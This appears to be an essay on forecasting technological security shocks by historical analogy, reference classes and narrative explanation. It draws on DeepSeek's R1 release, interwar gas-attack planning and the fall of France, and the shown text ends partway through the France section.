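# Forecasting technological security shocks from history and narrative when the mechanism is not understood

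## Technological security shocks and the evidence used to forecast them

A technological security shock is a development in technology, or in its use, that unexpectedly invalidates the assumptions behind security planning and forces a major response. One example is the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Americans had thought of the Soviet Union as technically backward, and in February 1958 the United States responded by founding a new research agency, ARPA. Governments and researchers who study particular technologies try to forecast such shocks, often before anyone can calculate or test what a technology will do. In those cases they rely on past cases, counts of past events and causal stories, and it is far from clear how reliable this evidence is.

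The definition follows *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), written for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Langan Riekhof and Lin use the term "strategic technological surprise" and add that it must alter a "strategic domain", which can be the economy or society as well as defence. It must surprise a decision maker who shapes policy on the matter, not just scientists or the public. It must also warrant a large shift of policy or resources, so, as they concede, policymakers partly decide whether a shock has occurred. These criteria make shocks hard to count. Developments that officials foresaw are excluded because they were not surprises, and those that officials ignored may be excluded because they prompted no response. A list of past shocks therefore contains only failed forecasts and is a poor sample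 of dangerous technologies in general.

### Where surprise can arise

Langan Riekhof and Lin distinguish six points in the life of a technology. A discovery may overturn accepted science. The discovery of prions in 1982, for example, overturned the view that an infectious agent needs DNA or RNA to replicate, and authorities eventually had to change how they protect food and blood supplies. A technology that everyone expects may arrive at an unexpected time, as the Soviet atomic bomb did in 1949, at least five years ahead of American estimates. People may also put a familiar device to a new use. Hobbyists bought quadcopter drones for aerial photography, but small units in Ukraine fly off-the-shelf models to scout, direct artillery and drop grenades, and armies have had to rethink how they protect their troops.

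The speed at which a technology spreads can also be surprising. Electric light took almost 70 years from Edison's bulb to reach most American households, while Facebook grew in about a decade from a network for college students into a source of news in many countries. Harm may appear long after a technology has proved useful. Asbestos had many industrial uses before anyone found that it causes cancer. Some technologies depend on others for their effect. The internet began as a way to link mainframe computers, and it reached ordinary people only through personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks.

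Asbestos has little to do with security, and the list illustrates types of surprise but does not show how often each occurs. Still, Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that unplanned uses and slow systemic effects will be a greater danger in future than the failure to foresee a particular invention. If they are right, knowing how a device works will often not be enough to forecast the surprise, because it comes from what people do with the device.

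### DeepSeek in January 2025

The main case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that began in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund's founder. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, the comparable model from the American company OpenAI, at a much lower price. A week later shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 18 percent. Charles Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, put the loss at $589 billion and noted that the shares rose by about 9 percent the next day. R1 also overturned an assumption in Washington that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale.

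The evidence against that assumption had been public for weeks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, describes V3, the model on which R1 builds. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a slowed version of an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. As Mok points out, that sum leaves out earlier research and the purchase of chips, so it is not comparable to the billions that American firms spend on data centres.

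Christopher Manning, a computer scientist who contributed to Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025), wrote that R1 surprised no one who closely followed open-source AI, since DeepSeek had released a preview of it in November 2024. The political scientist Amy Zegart said on a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that R1 surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of Stanford's AI faculty. *How DC Missed DeepSeek* quotes a writer who did not hear the company mentioned in Washington at any point in 2024. Dated documents support the experts' accounts, which matters because people tend to overestimate their own foresight once they know the outcome. Whether a release comes as a shock depends on what the observer already knew.

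An expert could also have checked the cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week after the release, Dario Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold a year. On that trend, a new model should have cost a third or a quarter as much as the leading American models of the year before. V3 was also weaker than those models, which accounted for about another factor of two in cost. With both factors combined, a model eight times cheaper would still be on the trend. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor, and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips, so he had a motive to play down the news.

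A later calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It used V3's size and general formulas for training compute to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This agreement shows that the reported figures are consistent with each other, but not how well the model performs. Outsiders also cannot verify how much data DeepSeek used.

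R1 surprised some researchers, including the bioengineer Russ Altman, who in the Stanford HAI collection called it an "unexpected demonstration" that better software could cut costs so much. R1 also does not clearly meet the second half of the definition. Mok found the political response "rather subdued" compared with the market's, and Zegart spoke of a near miss. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* noted that Nvidia's shares had since climbed far higher and that American firms still led in chips, model quality and sales.

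### Mechanisms, past cases and stories

Mechanistic evidence concerns the parts and processes by which a cause would produce its effect. Examples are the calculation of V3's training cost and an engineering test of a weapon. In the philosophy of medicine, *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) defines a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation is responsible for a phenomenon, for example a drug, a receptor and the binding that triggers an effect. Evidence of a mechanism can come from laboratory experiments, direct observation, established theory or simulation.

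Without such support, they warn, a description of a mechanism is merely a just-so story. This is true however technical the description sounds. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby on its back seemed more likely to choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths.

Historical evidence consists of past cases. In a historical analogy, a forecaster takes one past case, the source case, and infers that a new one, the target case, will resemble it in some further respect because the two are alike in known ones. People draw such analogies quickly. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that it was AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). The Washington think tank CSIS rejected the comparison in *DeepSeek’s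 Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, partly because three other Chinese laboratories had announced similar models at about the same time.

Instead of drawing comparisons, a forecaster can place the new case in a reference class of past cases and count how often an outcome occurred in that class, which gives the base rate. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, publishes data for one such class. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. R1 came about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and Amodei judged V3 close to American models seven to ten months older, so both lags fall within that range. Because the data run well past January 2025, they illustrate the method but do not prove that anyone could have used it to predict R1. Such figures also change over time. NDTV reports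 an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open models are now four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained why a forecast should start from a count of past cases. Planners usually take the inside view, reasoning from the details of their own project, and tend to underestimate its cost and duration. The outside view starts instead from how similar projects turned out. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a forecast cost of £320 million. Past projects implied that the promoters would need £400 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at the equivalent of £628 million in 2004 prices. The outside view had raised the estimate, but it was still far too low, as the reviewers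 had suspected it might be. The result also depends on the reference class, the set of past projects the forecaster chooses for comparison.

The inside view can rest on sound engineering or on a hopeful story, so it is not the same as mechanistic evidence. Stories are the third kind of evidence. A narrative explains an outcome by the particular sequence of events that led to it, and a scenario extends such a sequence into the future.

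Several explanations of DeepSeek's success soon appeared. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute it to American export controls, which kept the best chips from Chinese engineers and led them to write software that got more out of the chips they had. Amodei credits talented engineers and denies that the controls were the main cause, citing reports that DeepSeek owned some 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes the success to a combination of shrewd hardware purchases, in-house expertise and many small improvements.

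The choice among these explanations matters to a forecaster because they predict different effects from tighter controls. If shortage led to the efficiency, tighter controls may lead to more of it, as an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations warns. If chips and talent explain the model, tighter controls should hold later models back, as Amodei expects. The release of R1 is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show which effect to expect.

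### When mechanistic evidence is lacking

Mechanistic evidence existed before R1 surprised officials, but they had not read it. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame too little contact between government and researchers, and officials can fix that by asking someone who knows. Forecasting from history and narrative is harder when asking would not help or when the people who know will not answer. There are four such situations, and a real case may involve more than one.

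Sometimes no theory covers an effect, or the accepted theory rules it out. Prions in 1982 and cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei could fuse at ordinary temperatures, both contradicted what specialists believed. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that a breakthrough can be hard to tell from an error at the moment of discovery. Later work supported the prion claim but not cold fusion. A forecaster at the time could at best have asked how often such claims hold up. Langan Riekhof and Lin caution that a "nontrivial number" of supposed breakthroughs fail, but that is far too vague to serve as a base rate.

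More often, a theory exists but the key quantities are unknown. Few experts doubt that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used encryption, but it is unclear when someone will build one. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the arrival of such a computer within the next couple of years as a possible shock because of its timing. Forecasting DeepSeek's next model posed a similar problem on a smaller scale. The role of chips was well understood, but the forecast depended on how many the company had, and Amodei could not confirm the report of 50,000.

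People may also understand a technology well without understanding how others will respond to it. The makers of the quadcopter knew how it flew, but this didn't tell them what soldiers would do with it. Amodei had a clear account of R1's engineering and costs and still found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". More engineering data would not have explained the fall, because the missing part of the mechanism was investors' behaviour, on which past panics offer at least some evidence.

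Finally, the evidence may exist but be secret. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says that China operates models that are not public, so its true gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Secrecy also extends beyond rival states. The Washington Times (2025) described American policymakers as slowly admitting how little they know about what happens inside private laboratories. Secrecy also makes historical evidence incomplete, because a count of public cases omits the hidden ones. An adversary can also disguise what it is doing, as Russia did when it presented its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises.

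What the forecaster needs to know in each situation is how far a past case or a causal story should move a probability. Odds make the question exact. If E is a piece of evidence, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{shock})}{P(E \mid \text{no shock})}$$

Suppose the base rate gives a 5 percent chance of a shock within ten years, or odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is three times as likely with a coming shock as without one raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. A story that fits both outcomes equally well should leave the estimate at 5 percent, however vivid it is.

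Finding the ratio is the hard part. Without a theory, it depends on how often comparable claims have proved true. When quantities are unknown, it depends on whether past rates of progress carry over to the new technology. When the human response is uncertain, it depends on whether people in the case used for comparison faced a similar choice. Under secrecy, it depends on how often a working programme has existed when there was little public sign of one.

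## When an analogy with the past supports a forecast

In the 1930s British planners expected another war with Germany to bring gas attacks, because the last one had. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and the usual estimate is that gas had killed about 90,000 people by 1918. Britain had handed out some 38 million gas masks by September 1939, but the armies in Europe hardly used gas on the battlefield in the war that followed. The planners had reasoned by analogy from a source case, the First World War, to a target case, the next war. Philosophers of science have developed several tests for this kind of reasoning.

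### Similarities and causes

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life, since they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses his argument to illustrate Mary Hesse's 1966 distinction between horizontal and vertical relations. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between two cases, while vertical relations connect features within one case and, for Hesse, are causal. Reid listed horizontal relations but did not explain which of the shared features, if any, made life on Earth possible. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the shared features were causally related to the inferred one in the source case (here, Earth), and only if nobody had shown that an essential part of that relation was missing from the target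 (the other planets).

A closer match can mislead if we ignore the vertical relations. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the argument gives more support to life on ancient Mars, even though ancient Mars is the poorer match. Similarly, a long list of resemblances between two arms races is not by itself a reason to expect them to end the same way.

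Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as a crooked path and the ability to melt metals. Because metal points attracted the fluid, he inferred that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no mechanism that connected the twelve properties with attraction to points, but they occurred together in the laboratory, which was reason enough to propose an experiment.

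Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, keeps the distinction but loosens the conditions. The source case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. This connection can be causal, statistical or predictive. There must also be no known obstacle to extending it to the target case. A difference between the cases is an obstacle only if it affects something the connection depends on.

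A forecaster who knows little about the target case will know of few obstacles, so the condition about obstacles will be easy to meet. Even an argument that meets both conditions may show only that its conclusion deserves investigation, not that it is probable. For example, an analogy with 1915 could justify a study of gas attacks without justifying a forecast of 80 percent.

### Facts instead of rules

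John Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that an analogy works when some fact about the subject justifies the inference, and that investigators have to find this fact case by case. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain peaks up to four miles high. He compared them to peaks on Earth at sunrise. The inference was justified because the moving dark patches were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, so he could equally have compared the moon to a face turning towards a lantern.

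Norton's account of nuclear fission shows that one analogy can support some conclusions and not others. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds it together, while the electric repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. For a nucleus with $Z$ protons and $A$ particles in all, the model implies that it can hold together only if

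$$\frac{Z^2}{A} < 42.2$$

Uranium-238 has 92 protons, so the square of its proton number divided by its mass number is about 36. That is close enough to the liquid-drop model's limit for physicists to expect the nucleus to split easily. The same model predicted the energy levels of excited nuclei poorly. Physicists learned this by measuring the levels, and they could not have learned it by weighing the similarities between a nucleus and a drop against the differences.

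Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, but he thinks Norton's theory fits only some analogies. Investigators are often still trying to discover the fact that would justify the inference. Forecasters are usually in that position, since anyone who already knew the fact would hardly need the past case. Norton's standard is still useful to them, because meeting it requires looking for a particular fact about the new technology or its users instead of listing more resemblances.

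### Correlation and mechanism

A forecaster also has to establish that the connection in the source case was real. Philosophers of medicine have argued about how to do this since 2007, when Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what became known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, gives it as follows. To establish that $A$ causes $B$, researchers normally need to establish that the two are correlated and also that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. The correlation has to persist when they hold possible common causes $C$ fixed:

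$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid C)$$

Evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism each make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation can result from chance, bias or a common cause that nobody thought of, while a real mechanism can have no net effect because another mechanism cancels it. Two large studies found that the heaviest users of mobile phones had more of certain cancers, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judged the evidence of a mechanism to be weak and did not consider causation established. In 2002, IARC found the human evidence on aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, too limited to establish that it causes cancer. Some years later, with little new data on patients but much stronger evidence of the mechanism, the agency accepted that it does.

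Jeremy Howick, a critic of the thesis, points out that doctors accepted aspirin and general anaesthesia without knowing how they worked. Williamson answers that researchers need only show that a mechanism exists, not what it consists of. Enough large, well-run trials can do this by ruling out every other explanation of the correlation, though he concedes that such evidence is very rare. The reply saves the thesis but makes it less demanding, since statistical studies can now provide the evidence for both the correlation and the mechanism.

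Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, had already argued that the original wording was ambiguous. "Mechanistic evidence" might mean evidence from a particular kind of study, or evidence from any study that bears on a mechanism. The wording also didn't specify which mechanism researchers needed evidence of, or how much evidence they needed. Illari rejects the stronger versions of the thesis and supports two weaker ones. Requiring evidence of both correlation and mechanism, from any kind of study, is much easier to defend than requiring two separate kinds of study.

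Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that researchers don't need evidence of mechanisms to extend a causal claim to a new population. In their view, this evidence occasionally helps researchers design a trial, for example by suggesting that they compare ethnic groups, but researchers then use the trial's results to test the claim. They think evidence of mechanisms is reliable in what they call its negative role, but they doubt its positive role.

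The dispute matters less for forecasts from history than for drugs. Howick's examples rest on many patients, while the planners of the 1930s had one great war in which both sides used gas. A single war cannot establish a correlation, so the planners needed a well-supported account of why the armies of 1915 had used gas.

### The extrapolator's circle

Even when a past case is well understood, a forecaster still has to justify applying it to a new one. In 2008, the philosopher Daniel Steel described this problem as the "extrapolator's circle". To apply a causal claim about rats to humans, a researcher has to know that the two are alike in the relevant respects, but a researcher who already knew how the cause works in humans would not need to study rats. Steel adds that the two populations will nearly always differ in some way, so a useful method must work despite differences.

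His answer is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a mould poison that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, represents the mechanism as a chain from exposure $C$ to cancer $Y$:

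$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

Suppose humans and animals are most likely to differ at $Z$ and $E$, and the poison can cause cancer only through $E$. Researchers can then skip most of the chain and check whether exposure produces the expected change at $E$ in humans. If it does, any differences at earlier stages did not prevent the effect from reaching $E$.

The shortcut depends on knowing that the cause has no other route to the effect. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of DEHP, a chemical that causes liver tumours in rats and mice, because the mechanism seemed irrelevant to humans. By 2011 there was evidence of further pathways, some of them relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again. In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, Russo (2009) objects that several mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern, so the method may show that a cause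 matters in the target without showing how. The method also doesn't show how large the effect will be, which a forecaster needs to know to give a probability.

Khosrowi's objection is the most serious one for forecasting because a forecast often concerns a cause that has not yet occurred in the target case. With aflatoxin, researchers could look for traces of the poison because people had already eaten it and some had fallen ill. But suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one country and a second country is considering them. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have fished with them instead. Before anyone in the second country has received a net, no statistics from that country can show what people there will do with them. A trial there would show this, but it would also make the first country's experience unnecessary.

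Adjusting the numbers for known differences does not solve the problem. Khosrowi considers a policy $X$ whose effect on an outcome $Y$ depends on local conditions $W$:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta X} = b + gW$$

Let $X$ be extra schooling, $Y$ test scores and $W$ the amount of supplementary teaching. With the invented values $b = 2$, $g = 1$ and $W = 3$, the effect is 5 points. In a district where $W$ is 1, the formula gives 3 points. But suppose pupils there mock anyone who takes supplementary lessons, so the lessons do harm and $g$ is −1. The true effect is then 1 point. The district can measure $W$ in advance, but it may not learn $g$ until it has tried the policy.

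Khosrowi suggests using other kinds of evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. People may misjudge their own future behaviour or have reasons to lie about it, so researchers need to check the answers. Governments trying to predict a rival's use of a weapon face the same difficulty, and the rival has much stronger reasons to lie.

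### Why the gas forecast failed

The planners were right about what gas does to people. That part of their analogy with the First World War rested on a known mechanism, since gas would injure lungs and skin just as it had in 1918. Chemists had also made the weapons more lethal. In 1936 a German chemist discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, and Germany went on to produce some 12,000 tonnes of it. The analogy was a doubtful guide to whether a country that had gas would decide to use it.

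The better description of 1915 is that Germany began using gas because it expected an advantage that its enemy could not quickly match. Germany was stuck in a trench war and attacked troops who had neither proper masks nor gas of their own. The British did not reply in kind until the Battle of Loos, five months later. If we leave out these conditions and say only that great powers use the gas they have, the forecast for 1939 looks sound, because both sides had gas and now had bombers that could drop it on cities.

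On that description, there was a known obstacle in 1939. Each side had gas and masks from the start and could expect immediate retaliation, possibly against its cities, and fear of this counteracted the temptation to use gas. The analogy therefore failed Bartha's requirement that no known difference should block the connection, but planners could see this only after stating the connection precisely. Parkkinen and colleagues set a similar condition in medicine, that nothing in the target population may counteract the mechanism so strongly that it hides the effect.

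Two campaigns before 1939 fit this explanation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan began using it in China in 1937, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war, so the treaty alone was not enough to stop it. The later years of the First World War fit less well, because both sides kept using gas although each could retaliate. Perhaps the threat of retaliation works only before the first attack, because after that there is no mutual restraint left to preserve.

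Historians attribute the absence of gas attacks in the Second World War to fear of retaliation, but also to officers' dislike of gas, Hitler's reluctance, and a war of movement in which contaminated ground would have slowed the attacker. One war without gas is consistent with all of these explanations, though hindsight makes it easy to settle on retaliation. The outcome was not certain either. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them. A forecaster in 1939 should have given the use of gas a substantial probability, though not near-certainty.

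Using Steel's method, planners would have focused on the decision to use gas, because that was the stage where the two wars were most likely to differ. They could not observe that decision in advance. The closest equivalent to Khosrowi's interviews was the declarations by Britain, France and Germany in September 1939 that they would respect the ban if their enemies did. These were weak evidence, since a government planning a surprise attack would have said the same.

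The masks were still a sensible purchase. Williamson distinguishes establishing a causal claim from acting on it as a precaution, which can be right when acting takes few resources or not acting could do great harm. The masks may also have helped to make the forecast wrong, because an attacker gains less from attacking a protected population. Steel calls an intervention "structure-altering" if it changes the causal mechanism, and preparing for an attack can do this. When a forecast that prompted preparations fails, it is hard to tell whether the analogy was bad or the preparations worked.

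### Choosing a reference class

Even if the planners had counted cases, they would still have had to judge which past wars were similar to the one they feared. Only one past war had been fought between great powers that both came to have gas, and both sides used it, so the base rate for that class was 100 percent. Among all wars since 1918, the rate was low. The war they feared belonged to both classes. This is the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn described in 1866. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and counting cases does not determine which class to use. The planners who estimated casualties from bombing faced the same problem when they chose which First World War air raids to reason from.

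An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose that a laboratory announces a sensor that may be able to find submarines at great depth, and a government wants the probability of a technological security shock within ten years. Three reference classes seem relevant:

| Reference class | Base rate | First weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
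| New military sensors of all kinds | 2% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Announced advances in finding submarines | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Technologies that threatened a weapon that relies on hiding | 40% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted average** | | **12%** | **23.4%** |

The first average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent. With the weights reversed, it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 23.4 percent. The reversal multiplies the odds of a shock by about 2.2, even though nobody has learned anything new about the sensor. A piece of evidence would have the same effect if it were 2.2 times as likely with a coming shock as without one.

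The average would follow from probability theory if exactly one of the three rates applied to the sensor and each weight were the probability that its rate applied. But the sensor belongs to all three classes, so the relevant rate is the one for cases with all three features, and there may be no such cases to count. That rate could also fall outside the range of 2 to 40 percent. Fires are rare in rooms that contain petrol and in rooms where someone strikes a match, but they are much more likely in rooms with both.

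One way to defend a set of weights is to test them on older cases, forecasting each from the cases before it and keeping the weights that did best. This takes dozens of cases with known outcomes. The number of cases in each class also matters. If the 40 percent comes from two shocks in five cases, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 85 percent, compared with about 1 to 4 percent if the 2 percent comes from ten shocks in 500 cases. The narrower interval is a reason to trust the large class more, but not a decisive one, because most of the cases in that class may have nothing to do with submarines.

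Knowledge of causes can justify weights even when there are few cases. If the sensor detects something that a submarine cannot hide, such as its mass, the class of weapons that rely on hiding deserves more weight. If crews could defeat the sensor by slowing down, that class deserves less. Experts' ratings of similarity can also serve as weights, as in the structured analogies procedure, provided the experts give them before seeing the resulting forecast. A government with no such basis for its weights should not report 12 percent as if it came directly from the historical record. It would do better to report all three base rates and check whether its decision would differ between 2 percent and 40 percent.

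## What a narrative explanation of the past can say about the future

Historians can often explain an event that belongs to no useful reference class, such as the fall of France, by showing how one thing led to another. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and six weeks later France, which had one of the strongest armies in the world, signed an armistice. People have drawn lessons about new weapons from this defeat ever since, but even a good explanation of one war may be little help in predicting the next.

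### Laws, stories and predictions

In 1942 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that historians must explain events in the same way as physicists do. A car radiator bursts on a cold night because its owner forgot the antifreeze and because water expands when it freezes. The first is a particular condition and the second a general law, and together they imply the outcome:

$$\text{general laws} + \text{particular conditions} \Rightarrow \text{event}$$

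Historians seldom state laws, but Hempel thought they relied on unstated ones, for example that people migrate to regions with better living conditions. He called many of their accounts mere "explanation sketches". In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) argues that prediction has the same structure as explanation. If he is right, a complete explanation of the fall of France would also have allowed someone to predict it, and the same laws would apply to the next war.

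But nobody has found such laws. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) points out that generalisations about wars and revolutions all have exceptions and are too unreliable for prediction. It recommends looking for mechanisms that recur in different combinations. The social scientists Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly, for instance, found competition and radicalisation in both the French Revolution and the South African freedom movement, without claiming that the two were alike overall. A forecaster using this approach can apply a mechanism from a past case to a new one, but cannot assume that the new case will end the same way.

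Explaining events without laws raises two problems, according to *Essentially narrative explanations* (Roth, 2017). The first, logical formlessness, is that a narrative has no recognised logical form that justifies the step from earlier events to the outcome. The second, evaluative intractability, is that it is unclear how to assess an inference we can't identify. Roth answers that historians can compare rival narratives, much as scientists compare rival theories.

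That answer helps historians more than forecasters, because historians know which beginnings turned out to matter and forecasters have to guess. Roth thinks narratives are uniquely suited to explaining an event described in terms of what came later. For example, a future president of the United States starred in the 1951 film *Bedtime for Bonzo*, but nobody could have known this in 1951. Similarly, a history of DeepSeek's R1 begins with a hedge fund's side project in 2023 because of what happened in 2025. In 2023, DeepSeek was one of many new Chinese AI companies.

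### How evidence constrains a story

Stories about the past can still be well supported. *In defence of story-telling* (Currie and Sterelny, 2017) discusses 78 medieval chessmen, mostly of walrus ivory, found on the Scottish island of Lewis in the 19th century. The writer Nancy Marie Brown suggests that Margret the Adroit, an Icelandic craftswoman, carved them in the early 13th century. There is no direct evidence of this, but Iceland traded in walrus ivory from Greenland, few people could carve it so well, and a saga connects Margret with a bishop who spent money on church art. The evidence comes from archaeology and literature, and few stories fit all of it.

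Currie and Sterelny admit Brown's story is far from certain. They value it partly because it suggests further tests, such as chemically comparing the chessmen with other ivory Margret may have carved. They call speculation idle if it leads to no such tests.

Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, objects that a coherent story is only a hypothesis worth considering. The objection is fair if coherence means only that the parts of the story do not contradict each other, but Currie and Sterelny also mean that the story fits a large body of independent knowledge. Farrell proposes more definite standards: evidence that the events happened, evidence that each caused the next, and a measure of how much they raise the probability of the outcome. These standards are a good reply to the charge that narratives cannot be assessed.

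According to Farrell, we need a narrative when the connection between the starting point and the outcome is unstable, meaning it holds only under a few background conditions. Humans and chimpanzees share ancestors, so those ancestors alone cannot explain why humans think as they do. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy therefore adds intermediate events, most importantly that human ancestors began to raise their young cooperatively. Each added event should make the outcome more probable, given everything else in the story.

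A scenario cannot meet the first of these standards, because nothing in it has happened yet. A forecaster can still check whether people would have the resources for each step and whether the steps could occur in that order. Currie and Sterelny apply this kind of check to a model of how human cooperation began. The model assumes that people punished freeloaders only when enough others were willing to join in. But to judge whether enough others were willing, people needed signalling and coordination skills that probably evolved only once they were already cooperating. Such a check can rule out a scenario, but it does not show that the remaining ones are likely.

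Success in explaining the past is also weak evidence of skill at prediction. Cleland argues in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* that researchers often accept hypotheses about past events without any successful predictions, and that the predictions they do make are typically too vague to determine whether a hypothesis should be accepted.

### Simple and complex narratives

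In *Narratives, mechanisms and progress in historical science*, Currie distinguishes two kinds of narrative. A simple narrative has little causal detail and presents an event as an instance of a regularity. A complex narrative has much more detail, and no regularity covers all of it.

His simple case is "snowball earth", the hypothesis that ice covered the planet more than 600 million years ago. Ice reflects more sunlight than open water, so spreading ice cools the planet, which produces more ice. Beyond a certain point the process continues until the oceans freeze to the equator. The same explanation would apply to any planet with similar oceans and sunlight.

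Currie's complex case is the size of the sauropods, the long-necked dinosaurs. The longest reached about 30 metres, compared with 12 metres for the largest land mammal. *Against Simple Stories* (Currie 2015) attributes their size to several causes. Their long necks let them gather food without moving their bodies. They did not chew, so their heads could be small enough for such necks. They laid many eggs, so a small population of huge adults could recover from a disaster. More dangerous predators also made it an advantage to be too big to eat.

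The distinction suggests a forecasting rule that a simple narrative applies to any new case where the regularity holds, while a complex one mostly shows that an outcome is possible. Both of Currie's examples partly support this rule, but they also show where it needs correcting.

Snowball Earth shows that a known regularity can leave an event's timing and duration uncertain. Bird (2026), in *Seafloor clues to Snowball Earth*, reports that one of the two glaciations lasted about 56 million years and the other 4 million. Minsky, Wordsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated snowball–hothouse cycles within the Neoproterozoic Sturtian glaciation*, explain the longer one as a series of freezes with warm periods between them. The start may also have depended on particular circumstances. *The Franklin Large Igneous Province and Initiation of Snowball Earth* points to volcanic rock that formed in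 the wet tropics when the climate was already cool and removed carbon dioxide from the air as it weathered. Someone who understood the feedback could have predicted what would happen past the threshold, but not when the Earth would cross it or how long it would stay frozen. Timing is often what governments most need to know, as with a quantum computer that could break current encryption.

A complex narrative can sometimes apply to a new case as well, depending on how many of the particular circumstances the new case shares. Sauropods, for example, evolved record sizes repeatedly, according to Scientific American's *How Sauropod Dinosaurs Became the Biggest Land Animals Again and Again*. Sander (2013), in *An Evolutionary Cascade Model for Sauropod Dinosaur Gigantism*, finds no feature of the global environment that accounts for their size, which suggests that their inherited features were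 decisive. The narrative would therefore be a reasonable basis for a forecast about another line of sauropods, which would share those features, but not about a line of mammals.

Explanations of past events also tend to become more complex as researchers test them. Currie's *Going Complex* describes four simple hypotheses about sauropod size. One was that plants were poor in nutrients, so sauropods needed bigger bodies to digest more of them, but experiments on similar modern plants found normal nutrient levels. Another was that the air contained more oxygen, but sauropod size did not follow changes in oxygen. The other two, about long necks and how large bodies keep heat, are becoming parts of a larger explanation. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about a simple story that appears soon after a shock, since few people have had time to test it.

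### The fall of France

In the simple story of 1940, Germany had understood what tanks and aircraft could do together, while France was still preparing for the trench warfare of 1918. Fast armoured divisions with air support broke through the French line and reached the Channel before the defenders could react. This story relies on a general rule that an army that masters a new way of fighting quickly defeats one that has not.

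The number of weapons on each side does not explain the result. Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks. France had more than 3,000, many of them with thicker armour and better guns. Germany did have more aircraft at the front, and its tanks were better supplied with radios. But only ten of its divisions were armoured, and most of its army walked and used horses to pull guns and supplies.

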